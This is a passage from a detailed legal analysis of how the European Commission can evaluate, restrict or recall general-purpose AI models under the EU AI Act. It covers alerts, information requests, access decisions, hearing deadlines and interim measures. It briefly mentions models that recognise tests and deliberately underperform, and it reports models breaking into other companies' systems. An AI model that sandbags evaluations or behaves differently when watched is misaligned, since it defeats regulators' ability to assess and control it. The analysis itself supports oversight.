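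The panel's lack of direct access to companies' internal documents is a bigger difficulty. It can ask the Commission to request them from a provider if at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree. The AI Office also has two weeks to process this request, and may refuse it. If the panel needed confidential documents before it could write an alert, it would have to go through two weeks of processing, the provider's time to answer, its own vote and two more weeks of processing. That could easily take an estimated six to eight weeks.

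In an emergency, the alert is therefore useful more for the support it gives the Commission than for its speed. If the provider disputed the danger, the Commission could point to the judgment of a majority of the panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, so the panel has had little time to develop a routine for urgent cases.

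### Complaints and whistleblowers

Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to an approved code of practice. It also gives downstream providers, firms that build products on someone else's model, the right to complain to the Commission. According to Help Net Security, the firm uses the complaint form to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give its reasons for alleging that the model's provider has breached its duties, and attach any evidence it has.

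Firms that build products on a model are well placed to notice problems early, because they see how it behaves with thousands of real customers. But their complaints aren't anonymous, and a firm may not want to antagonize the company that supplies its model. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a complaint.

Ordinary users have no formal channel of this kind. The AI Office runs a general complaints tool, but it does not cover model providers' duties. A user who discovers that a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent would have to tell the provider, a national authority or a journalist.

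The whistleblower tool is more promising for serious dangers, because insiders may know about a danger that the provider has decided not to report and that its customers cannot see. Engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, through a secure inbox that also lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions.

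The Commission would find it hard to base an order directly on such a tip, because it would have to give the provider its reasons, and a detailed internal document might reveal who had leaked it. It would be more practical to use the tip to write a precise request for information, so that the evidence in the order comes from the provider's own answer. This protects the source but adds the time the provider needs to reply.

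### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they supply.

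The law sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline. Article 13 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation requires the Commission to consider all the interests concerned, in particular the right to be heard and the need to move quickly. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission can refuse if a delay would harm the investigation. Periods start on the next working day, so the period for a request that arrives on a Friday normally starts on Monday.

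The Commission could more easily defend a short deadline for documents that already exist. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories keep an up-to-date description of each model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures, to give the AI Office on request. They also have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they need not compile those records until the Office asks for them. As an estimate, the Commission could demand the up-to-date descriptions within three to seven days in an emergency. An ordinary request with dozens of questions would more likely allow two to four weeks, especially if engineers have to write new explanations.

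The power has several limits:

- **Purpose.** The Commission can ask only for what it needs to assess compliance. This is a weak limit for a model with systemic risk, because its provider has a duty to assess and mitigate the danger, so almost any question about the danger concerns compliance. It matters more for smaller models, whose providers mostly owe documentation.
- **Addressee.** Article 91 covers the model's provider, and nobody else. The cloud company that hosts the model and the customers who use it can decline to answer.
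- **Interviews.** AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews, so in a case about a model alone, it would probably have to rely on employees who agreed to talk.
- **Self-incrimination.** In competition cases, the EU courts have allowed the Commission to demand facts and documents, but not to force a company to admit that it broke the law. A model provider would surely claim the same protection.

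Another limit is that every answer comes from the company under investigation. The Commission can fine the company for a misleading answer, but only if it finds out that the answer was misleading. To check a disputed claim about what a model can do, the AI Office has to test the model.

### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 on two grounds, one much faster than the other. It can evaluate compliance only after receiving insufficient answers to an information request, but it can investigate systemic risks without requesting information first. The European Commission's text of the article says such an investigation may follow "in particular" from a qualified alert, so an alert is not required.

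In an emergency involving one of the most advanced models, the AI Office would therefore choose the second ground and save the two to four weeks that an ordinary information request takes. It can still send questions while the tests are running. If the model is not classified as having systemic risk, the Commission would first have to designate it or go through the information request, and either would add time.

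The AI Office must consult the AI Board on both grounds, which takes time. The Act doesn't require the Board to agree, and it sets no period for the consultation. An urgent consultation by email might take an estimated two to four days. If the Office waited for a scheduled meeting and gave member states time to prepare, two to three weeks would be a more realistic estimate.

Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model, with no exception for evaluations that follow a qualified alert. Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers after such an alert once it has "informed" the Board, which is less than consulting it. But relying on Article 90 to skip the consultation would save only a few days, and the provider could use the omission to try to get the evaluation overturned. The AI Office could save those days more safely by consulting the Board about each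 of the leading models before any problem arises. The wording seems to allow this, although the Board might reasonably ask what it was giving its opinion on.

### What access the Commission can demand

Once the AI Office has decided to evaluate a model, the Commission asks the provider for access to it. In an emergency, the Commission would skip the optional structured dialogue or hold it at the same time.

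Under Article 2 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, the access decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without these, a provider could formally comply while giving testers a connection too slow to run thousands of test questions. The Regulation lists the kinds of access below. The right-hand column gives examples of what testers could do with each.

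| Kind of access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| API | See how the model behaves for paying customers, with its safeguards on |
| Internal access, up to everything the provider's employees have | Test versions with fewer safeguards, if staff can use them |
| Source code | Check how the filters and other software around the model work |
| Model weights | Find out whether somebody could remove the safeguards by training the model further |
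| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the provider protects the weights against theft |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Look for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train the model to answer them well, or prepare its defence before the results came in. The Commission can demand this only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Switching off all logs on a model that many other customers are also using would be hard to justify, so the provider would probably have to set up a separate copy for the testers.

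The access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, which favours narrow requests. To find out whether customers can get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot, testers need the API and perhaps a version without safeguards, but not the weights. Requesting the weights would invite a dispute, and a second copy of a dangerous model would give thieves another target. The Regulation does not say where the tests take place, so the Commission could avoid moving the weights by letting its testers work on the provider's computers.

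The provider must give access without undue delay and within a time limit that the Commission sets case by case. A few days should be enough for API access, because companies open accounts for new customers every day. Access like an employee's would take longer, since the provider has to set up accounts, security checks and a separate copy of the model. One to two weeks seems a realistic estimate if the provider cooperates. The rules on extensions are the same as for information requests.

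### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can let its own staff run the evaluation or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 4 of the Procedural Regulation offers several ways to appoint them, and they vary enormously in speed:

1. **Members of the scientific panel.** The Commission can appoint them directly, with no selection procedure. This is the quickest way to bring in outsiders, probably a matter of days.
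2. **A standing list.** The Commission can draw up a list of experts in advance through a public call, and then choose from it without a further procedure. This is about as quick as using the panel, provided that the list already exists.
3. **A new public call.** The Commission publishes its selection criteria and waits for applications.
4. **A public procurement procedure.** The Commission buys the evaluation as a service under the EU's financial rules.

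The third and fourth routes are far too slow for an emergency. The closest precedent for a public call is the one for the scientific panel, which the Commission opened on 16 June 2025. It announced the members fifty weeks later, on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A call for a handful of testers wouldn't take that long, because the panel needed 60 members with a spread of nationalities, but it would still take months.

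Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check their independence, considering shared ownership or staff, earlier work for the Commission, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months. It must also assess whether the expert has proper security arrangements. The Commission takes these factors into account, but none is an automatic bar. This helps because providers normally hire independent external evaluators to test their systemic-risk models under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, so the most experienced firms will often have worked for a provider recently.

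Panel members raise fewer of these problems, because their terms of office forbid employment or compromising contracts with a provider, and their declarations of interest are public. But they sit on the panel as individuals. A professor may know how to test a model for dangerous chemistry but have no secure laboratory to do it in, so the AI Office would have to supply the equipment and much of the labour.

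A provider can object to an expert in writing if it thinks the expert lacks independence or competence. The Regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. If the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point, the Commission may end the expert's appointment, but it need not. A well-founded objection halfway through the tests could delay the evaluation by a week or two while a replacement started again.

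### The talks over Claude Mythos

The Commission's experience in spring 2026 shows how slow access can be without the legal power to compel it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier still could not say whether it would get access. He also avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for it. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, while European authorities knew very little about it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative.

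This is a weak precedent for an evaluation today, because in the spring the Commission had no enforcement powers and could only make requests. Now it can adopt an access decision with a time limit and fine a provider that ignores it.

Some of the delay would remain, though, because not all of it came from Anthropic. Even after OpenAI had offered access, the Commission had not decided who would receive it. Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital department as possibilities. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep access from falling into the wrong hands, he said only that it would take the necessary precautions. If the Commission had to settle these questions during an emergency, the tests could not start until it had done so, even if the provider were ready.

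### How many people can do this work

Published figures put the unit in charge of the most advanced models at 35 to 37 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave the figure of 36 a few days before the enforcement powers began. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, reported 37 officials, and a researcher quoted in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS estimated about 35. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole AI Office has about 145 employees and that proper supervision would probably take more than 150. AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but it isn't clear whether these were new recruits or the same team.

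tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct background in AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's work on AI safety, came from Google. At least one specialist who had tested models for OpenAI before joining has already left. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain thinks the Commission needs to offer competitive salaries and secure contracts to attract such specialists.

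Thirty-six people are probably enough for a single emergency. If an urgent evaluation occupied ten of them full-time, which is a guess, the rest could still handle documents and correspondence. But two urgent evaluations at once would take more than half the unit away from other work, and cases can arise close together. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within days of each other that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Outside experts would help, but AI Office staff would have to brief them, arrange their access and turn their results into a legal document.

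### How long an evaluation would take

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* provides the most useful benchmark for how long testing takes. It recommends giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks. This recommendation is for providers and does not bind the AI Office, but the Office would struggle to justify completing a full evaluation in less time than it expects companies to spend on theirs.

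Testing takes weeks because it's easy to underestimate what a model can do. Under the Code, testers have to work at least as hard as a realistic attacker to draw out a dangerous ability, and guard against models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly. They also need to repeat tests, correct faults in their own software and check whether a low score only means that the model refused to answer. An evaluation that skips these steps could miss a danger or produce a result that the provider's lawyers would discredit.

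The UK's AI Security Institute is the AI Office's closest public counterpart, but companies give it access voluntarily. Its experience is therefore a better guide to what testing involves than to how long a reluctant provider would take to grant access.

The table adds up how long the stages take for a systemic-risk model whose provider cooperates. All the figures are estimates except the four-week minimum for a full set of tests, which comes from the Code.

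| Stage | Urgent, one narrow question | Ordinary, full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI Board | 2 to 4 days | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Access decision, and time for the provider to comply | 4 to 7 days | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Testing | 1 to 2 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Written findings | 2 to 3 days | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **15 to 28 days** | **11 to 15 weeks** |

The estimates in the urgent column assume API or similar access, testers from the AI Office or the scientific panel, and one clear question, such as whether a published trick makes the model write working attack software. They also assume that the AI Office has done or at least rehearsed such an evaluation before, so the first one will probably take longer than the table shows.

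A short evaluation is also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If testers reproduce the dangerous behaviour within a week, the Commission has strong evidence and can stop testing. If they fail, a more patient attacker might still succeed, so the Commission would have to decide whether to keep testing, drop the case or act on what it already knew.

The AI Office could shorten this process by evaluating the leading models before an emergency. Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. If the Office already had a working connection to each provider, a secure place to run tests and earlier results for comparison, it could probably answer a narrow question in about a week.

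## How much time does the provider's right to be heard add?

Once the AI Office has its evidence, the Commission normally has to tell the provider what it plans to order and give it at least ten working days to answer. That is usually two calendar weeks, but more than three over Christmas. The Commission also needs time to consider the answer, so about three weeks is a more realistic estimate than two. In an urgent case, it can issue the order first and hear the provider afterwards.

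Providers also have a right to comment before a fine. That hearing lasts at least 21 days and has much more detailed rules, but a provider facing a withdrawal or recall cannot rely on those rules.

### The hearing before a restriction, withdrawal or recall

The AI Act's hearing rules for these measures come from Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the general EU law on taking unsafe products off the market. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, applies Article 18 "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. Legislators wrote Article 18 for national authorities that police physical products, so here the Commission replaces the national authority and the model's provider replaces the manufacturer.

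The text of Article 18 on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's online law database, imposes these duties:

- **Hearing.** Before taking a measure, the authority must give the company an opportunity to comment within "an appropriate period of not less than 10 working days".
- **Reasons.** The measure must state the exact grounds on which it rests.
- **Notification.** The authority must send the measure to the company without delay and explain how, and by when, the company can challenge it.
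- **Urgency.** If the matter is too urgent for a prior hearing, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

Because the period must also be "appropriate", ten working days may not always be enough. If the case concerns a single incident that the provider reported, ten should be enough because the provider already knows the facts. If the Commission relies on thousands of test results that the provider has never seen, the provider could reasonably ask for longer to repeat some of the tests.

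Article 18 does not specify what the Commission must send the provider at the start, or whether the provider responds in writing or at a meeting. But the provider cannot comment usefully without knowing the Commission's case, so the notice should identify the planned measure, the facts behind it and the Commission's reasons for rejecting milder measures. If the Commission later wants to rely on a new ground, it will probably have to let the provider comment again, which could add another ten working days.

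Article 94 gives these rights only to the model's provider, not to firms that have built products on the model, although a recall might hurt some of them more than the provider. These firms can still write to the Commission, which would need to know about the effects on customers to judge whether the measure was proportionate. However, if the Commission opened fine proceedings because a downstream provider complained, the Procedural Regulation requires it to let that firm comment before closing them.

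### Does the AI Office have to wait before it investigates?

Article 18 applies to "any measure, decision or order". Taken literally, that would include a decision demanding access to a model for testing, and perhaps a formal request for documents. The provider could then insist on ten working days before the AI Office started its tests and another ten before the Commission ordered a withdrawal.

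This reading is unlikely to succeed. The Market Surveillance Regulation also lets national authorities carry out unannounced inspections, which would make no sense if they had to give companies two weeks' warning. Article 18 seems to protect companies against the outcome of an investigation, and a company can contest the evidence before the authority decides. For model evaluations, the Procedural Regulation requires a time limit for access but no earlier hearing.

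Still, an access decision binds the provider and may require it to hand over source code or model weights, so the provider's argument has some chance of success. The Commission could protect itself by stating in the access decision why the tests are urgent. If a court accepted the argument in a non-urgent case, an evaluation would take at least two weeks longer.

### What the Charter and the courts require

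Both hearings give effect to Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration, which entitles everyone to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. Article 41 also gives people access to their file, subject to confidentiality, and requires the institution to give reasons. The Charter does not specify a number of days, so the ten working days and the 21 days come from ordinary legislation.

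No EU court has yet ruled on the period in Article 94, but two older judgments from customs and trade law are useful guides. In Sopropé (2008), a Portuguese shoe importer complained that it had too little time to respond to a demand for customs duties. National law allowed eight to fifteen days. The Court of Justice accepted such a period in principle, but left the national court to check whether the importer had really been able to present its views in the circumstances.

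That judgment suggests that ten working days is not too short in itself. A provider would have to show why it needed longer in its own case, for example because the evidence was unusually technical or arrived late. This would be harder for a large AI company to show than for a small importer, because the company has lawyers and engineers who know the model.

The Court also required the national court to check whether enough time had passed between the importer's reply and the decision for the authorities to have taken the reply into account. If a provider sent a detailed technical rebuttal on the last evening of the reply period and the Commission issued its order the next morning, the provider's lawyers would surely cite this requirement to challenge the order.

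In Foshan Shunde (2009), the Court of Justice annulled an anti-dumping duty, an extra import duty on goods sold unfairly cheaply, on a Chinese company's ironing boards. The law gave companies at least ten days to comment on the Commission's final case, but the Commission sent its proposal to the Council before the ten days had run out. The company did not have to prove that the outcome would have been different, only that this could not be ruled out because it could have defended itself better with the full ten days.

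This is probably the closer precedent, because it also concerned a fixed minimum that the legislators had set for the Commission. Issuing an ordinary recall after eight working days would save the Commission little time and give the provider an easy ground for annulment. The Commission would be safer waiting, or explaining in the order why the matter was too urgent for a prior hearing.

### The hearing before a fine

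Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, which set out the provisional case in writing. Under Article 7 of the Commission's Procedural Regulation, the provider then has at least 21 calendar days to answer. The Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The draft that the Commission published for comment in March 2026 gave providers at least 14 days to respond, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text gives them a week more but keeps the draft's 50-page limit, which Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* also describes.

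The deadline is more likely to constrain a provider than the 50-page limit is. The Annex allows up to 4,700 characters per page, so 50 pages can hold 235,000 characters, or very roughly 40,000 words. The provider's own annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length.

The provider must write its observations in an official EU language and attach a translation of any supporting document that is not in one. American companies can send their internal papers in English, but a Chinese provider might spend much of the three weeks on translations. All documents need a qualified electronic signature, a digital signature with special legal status under EU law. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, the document counts as not received, although the sender gets a chance to correct the problem.

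A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgment, so filing late on the last evening is risky. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives after the deadline.

A company gets more time to contest a fine than to contest the loss of the entire EU market. The usual justification would be that a fine punishes past conduct and little gets worse while the Commission waits, whereas a recall should end an ongoing danger. Article 94 preserves any "more specific procedural rights" in the Act, but this is a weak basis for claiming the 21 days for a recall. The Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, on evaluations and fines, and Article 1 of the Regulation limits its scope to those two subjects.

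### Who can see the Commission's file

In fine proceedings, the provider can ask for access to the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out.

Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions. The provider names a limited number of them, and they must accept the Commission's terms of disclosure. They cannot show the documents to the provider. If one of them goes to work for the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, the Commission must be told promptly. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

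The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. A provider therefore cannot demand the panel's drafts or its correspondence about an alert, though the Commission may disclose them if it needs them to prove a breach.

Disputes over confidential documents proceed in steps of one week:

1. The external advisers have one week after receiving access to ask for a version of a document that the provider itself may read, or for access for additional advisers.
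2. If the Commission intends to disclose something that its owner considers confidential, the owner has one week to object.
3. If the owner objects, the Commission can decide to disclose the information anyway, but no sooner than one week after it has notified the owner of that decision.

If each step takes its full week, a single document can use up the entire three-week minimum period for the provider's answer. The Regulation does not suspend that period, so the provider would have to ask for an extension, on the same terms as for an information request.

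The Commission can avoid much of this delay by settling confidentiality before it sends the findings. If a company does not justify its confidentiality claims in time, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also provide redacted copies instead of full access to avoid a disproportionate delay.

None of these file rules applies to a recall, but Article 41 of the Charter does, so the Commission could hardly keep the main evidence from the provider. It would be sensible to attach the test results and other key documents to the notice. This would often be quick, because the provider would have supplied most of the documents itself. A whistleblower's report, or the security records of a company that the model had attacked, would be harder to share, because the Commission might have to summarise the evidence without revealing its source. That could delay the notice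 by an estimated two or three days.

If the Commission pursued a fine and a recall at the same time, the provider's advisers might also find material in the file from the fine proceedings that helped them contest the recall. Article 8 of the Procedural Regulation allows recipients of the documents to use them in related administrative or court proceedings under the Act.

| Rule | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine |
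|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer | 10 working days | 21 calendar days |
| Exception for urgency | Yes | No |
| What the Commission sends first | A notice, in no prescribed form | Preliminary findings |
| Length of the answer | No limit | 50 pages, plus annexes |
| Access to the file | Only the general right in the Charter | Detailed rules, after the preliminary findings |
| One-week steps for confidential documents | No | Yes |
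| Extensions | Possible, probably on the same terms | Possible, on a reasoned request before the deadline |
| Start of the period | Next working day | Next working day |

### Counting the days over Christmas

*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the general rules for EU time limits. The day of the event that starts a period does not count. Working days are all days except Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. A period in calendar days includes weekends and holidays, but if its last day is one of these, the period continues until the end of the next working day.

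A provider could dispute whether the Procedural Regulation's rule that periods start on the next working day covers a recall. Article 12 refers to all time limits under the AI Act, but Article 1 limits the Regulation to evaluations and fines. The dispute would not affect the hearing before a recall, because a period of ten working days cannot begin on a Saturday under either reading.

If the Commission set a very short deadline in an urgent case, a weekend could extend it. A two-day deadline for comments set on a Friday would end on Tuesday night, even if the Commission wanted an answer over the weekend.

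The relevant public holidays are those of the member state or EU institution where the action takes place. The provider sends its comments to the Commission, so the Commission's holidays are the natural ones to use. An American company could not claim extra time for Thanksgiving. A provider whose representative is in Madrid or Vienna might argue that it is acting there, so 8 December, a holiday in Spain and Austria, should not count.

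The dates below assume a Christmas closure based on related calendars. The European Parliament's *Public holidays and office closing days during 2026* (2025) closes the Parliament from Thursday 24 December 2026 to Friday 1 January 2027, and work resumes on Monday 4 January. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 March 2024 on public holidays in 2025* (2024) sets a similar closure, from 24 to 31 December 2025. BEREC Office's *Public Holidays for 2027* (2026), the calendar of the agency that supports the EU's telecoms regulators, lists no holidays between the New Year break and 25 March.

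| Commission sends its notice or findings | Last day to answer before a recall | Last day to answer before a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 December 2026 | Friday 18 December (14 days later) | Monday 4 January 2027 (31 days later) |
| Wednesday 23 December 2026 | Friday 15 January 2027 (23 days later) | Monday 25 January 2027 (33 days later) |

If the notice goes out on 4 December, the ten working days run from Monday 7 December to Friday 18 December. The Commission could in theory adopt the order on Saturday, but Monday 21 December, 17 days after the notice, is more likely. For a fine, day 21 would be Sunday 27 December, so the deadline moves to the next working day, which is 4 January because of the year-end closure.

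If the notice goes out on 23 December, the first working day afterwards is 4 January. The provider has until 15 January, and the earliest working day for an order is Monday 18 January. The extra non-working days make the hearing nine days longer than with the notice of 4 December.

A one-day delay a little earlier in the month would have the worst effect. If the Commission sent a notice on Tuesday 8 December, it could adopt an order on Wednesday 23 December, the last working day before the closure. If it sent the notice one day later, the provider's time to respond would run until the end of 23 December, and an order on the next working day would come on 4 January, twelve days later. The rules on counting do not forbid the Commission to adopt an order during its holidays, so it could avoid this if enough officials were available on 24 December.

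### How long the hearing would take in practice

After the last day for comments, the Commission has to read them, check any new technical claims and explain in the order why the comments did not change its decision. In a narrow case, that should take about three to five working days. Together with the legal minimum period for comments, the hearing would add about 17 to 21 calendar days outside holiday periods. A complicated case, with a two-week extension and new test results to check, would probably add five to six weeks.

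Some of this time can overlap with other work. The Commission could send the notice while the AI Office was still testing the model, if it already had enough evidence to support the order. If the tests later revealed a new reason for withdrawal, the Commission would have to leave it out or give the provider time to answer it. In Foshan Shunde, the Commission revised its case and then cut short the ten days allowed for a reply, which is a reason not to send an unfinished case.

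The provider can also shorten the hearing. A company that wants to settle quickly could answer within three days and confirm in writing that it has nothing to add. It would then have little reason to complain if the Commission did not wait the remaining seven days. It might also offer to suspend the dangerous feature while the two sides discuss a permanent solution, which would make the length of the hearing much less important.

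Hearing the provider before withdrawing a downloadable model would give people at least two weeks to download it if news of the plan leaked, and the provider could not take those copies back. The Commission would therefore have a strong reason to invoke urgency and hear the provider only after the files had been removed from the download page.

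## Can the Commission act first and hear the provider afterwards?

Yes, in an emergency the Commission has two legal ways to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market before it hears the provider. It can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 of the AI Act and postpone the hearing because the matter is urgent. It can also use Article 5(3) of its own Procedural Regulation to order an interim measure, a temporary order that comes before any final decision.

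Article 93 is the safer choice. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote Article 93 into the Act. The Commission wrote Article 5(3) itself, and it is doubtful that the Act allowed it to. Article 5(3) also fits fewer cases, because it requires a probable breach of the Act as well as a danger.

### How the urgency exception works

Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lets the Commission skip the usual ten working days only if urgency makes an earlier hearing "not possible". The urgency must come from health or safety requirements, or from another public interest that the relevant law protects. A model that helps people make a nerve agent clearly qualifies, but a missing summary of training data qualifies only if the Commission can explain why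 it could not wait two weeks.

To establish that hearing the provider first was "not possible", the Commission would have to show that serious harm was likely during those ten working days and that only an immediate order could prevent it. Its case would be strong if attackers were already using the model or people were about to download its weights, but weak if the provider had already switched off the dangerous feature and promised in writing to leave it off until the hearing ended. A provider can therefore usually secure a hearing before any order by voluntarily pausing the feature.

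The Commission could also undermine its claim of urgency by working slowly. If it spent three weeks drafting an order on evidence it already had, it could have heard the provider in that time. This objection would be weaker if tests confirmed the danger only at the end of the three weeks. Even an urgent order must state its exact grounds, so the Commission should record in it when it learned each important fact.

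Article 94 of the Act applies Article 18 as a whole, and the exception in Article 18 is in the same sentence as the right. A provider might argue that Article 94 carries over only the rights and not the exception, because its heading, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, refers to "procedural rights", but this argument is weak.

Under Article 18, the Commission must either give the provider at least ten working days to comment or act without a prior hearing. Many emergencies leave time for something in between, such as a call the same evening and written comments within 48 hours. The Commission would be wise to offer this, because the Charter's right to be heard applies in any case and the provider may know of a quicker fix. A short hearing would not replace the full one afterwards.

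The Commission can also limit the exception to the part of the order that cannot wait. If criminals were using a model to break into company networks, the Commission could immediately restrict the model to vetted customers, then give the provider ten working days to comment on a complete withdrawal. A court would find this easier to accept than an immediate withdrawal.

### The hearing and review after an urgent order

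Article 18 does not set a number of days for the hearing and review that must follow an urgent order. But it entitles the provider to "that opportunity", which seems to mean the full ten working days, so a provider could probably insist on them.

The provider would have little reason to use the whole reply period, because its model is off the market in the meantime. If it replied within three days and the Commission took three to five working days to consider the reply, the review could end about ten days after the order. If the provider used the whole period, the review would take about 17 to 21 days, as long as an ordinary hearing. These estimates assume no holidays and no new testing.

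The order stays in force during the review, even if the Commission is late, so a provider still waiting after a month would have to go to court. After the review, the Commission can confirm, narrow or lift the order. It should be willing to lift an order that rested on a mistake, because the provider had no chance to correct the mistake beforehand.

### What Article 5(3) requires

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures by decision, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It sets three conditions:

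1. The Commission has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.
2. The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
3. The Commission has made a prima facie finding, meaning a provisional finding on first examination, that the provider has infringed the Act.

One advantage of the power over Article 93 is that the Commission "orders" an interim measure "by decision", so a provider cannot argue that it received only a request.

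Article 5(3) is also broader in one respect, because stopping supply is only an example of what the Commission can order. The Commission could presumably also order a provider to switch off one tool, block one kind of question or keep its usage records. An interim measure could therefore change a model's safeguards without the evaluation that Article 93(1)(b) requires. That would be useful in an emergency, but it is also a reason to doubt that the power is lawful.

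The evidence of a breach does not have to be conclusive. In competition law, the Commission once refused to order interim measures because it saw no "clear and flagrant" infringement, but the EU's Court of First Instance held in La Cinq (1992) that this standard was too strict. If courts read Article 5(3) the same way, an incident report and a gap in the provider's risk assessment could be enough evidence.

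### Three test cases

Suppose a provider releases a model that writes working attack software, even though its internal tests had shown this before release. The model is in the systemic-risk class, so the provider breached Article 55 by doing nothing about the problem. The Commission could act under either Article 93(1)(c) or Article 5(3), but it should base the order on Article 93(1)(c) and cite Article 5(3) as an additional ground. If a court later rejected the Article 5(3) ground, the order could still stand, provided that its reasons met the conditions of Article 93 on their own.

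Article 5(3) does not expressly require the breach to have caused the danger. Taken literally, it would let the Commission stop a model because it was good at writing attack software and its provider had no copyright policy. A court would probably reject this, because the measure has to be "based on" the finding of an infringement, and adopting a copyright policy would not make the model safer.

Suppose a provider met its obligations by testing its model thoroughly, fixing the problems it found and reporting to the AI Office on time. Two months after release, researchers discover a dangerous ability that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The Commission cannot use Article 5(3) because it cannot point to an infringement. It could still use Article 93(1)(c), which does not mention a breach, although the provider would dispute whether the Commission can use it without one.

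The provider might also argue that, by writing Article 5(3), the Commission accepted that it can act urgently only if a breach is probable. Article 5(2) of the Procedural Regulation is a good answer, because it preserves the Commission's powers under the Act before proceedings open. An implementing act also cannot take away a power that the legislators granted.

This gap in Article 5(3) may close quickly, because the duty to mitigate systemic risks continues after release. A provider that learns of a new danger and does nothing for a week may then be in breach. But the gap would stay open while a provider was working hard on a fix that took time, and for many older models whose providers are still in the grace period.

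Breaking a commitment in the voluntary code of practice does not in itself infringe the Act, although it would be useful evidence of an infringement.

Suppose the Commission has opened proceedings against a provider for poor risk assessment, and a month later somebody uses the model to attack a power grid. On its wording, Article 5(3) applies only "before opening proceedings", so the Commission could no longer use it. It would then have less power to act urgently against a provider already under proceedings than against one it had just started to look at.

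The Swedish text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, contains the same condition, so this does not look like a translation error. The drafters may have meant that the Commission can act *even* before it opens proceedings, since the preceding paragraph and a recital both say this about its other powers. But a provider facing the loss of the EU market would hold the Commission to the words it published.

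Closing the proceedings and starting again would not solve the Commission's problem. Under Article 6 of the Procedural Regulation, it closes proceedings when it finds no grounds for a fine, and such a finding would be hard to reconcile with a provisional finding that the provider broke the law. The Commission could more plausibly argue that the open proceedings concern different conduct. If they were about copyright, for example, an interim measure over poor security would come before any proceedings on security.

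The Commission's simplest option is to use Article 93, because nothing in the Act ends that power when proceedings begin. It will lose the option of an interim measure on the day it opens proceedings, so it also has a practical reason to consider one before then.

### No end date, review or hearing

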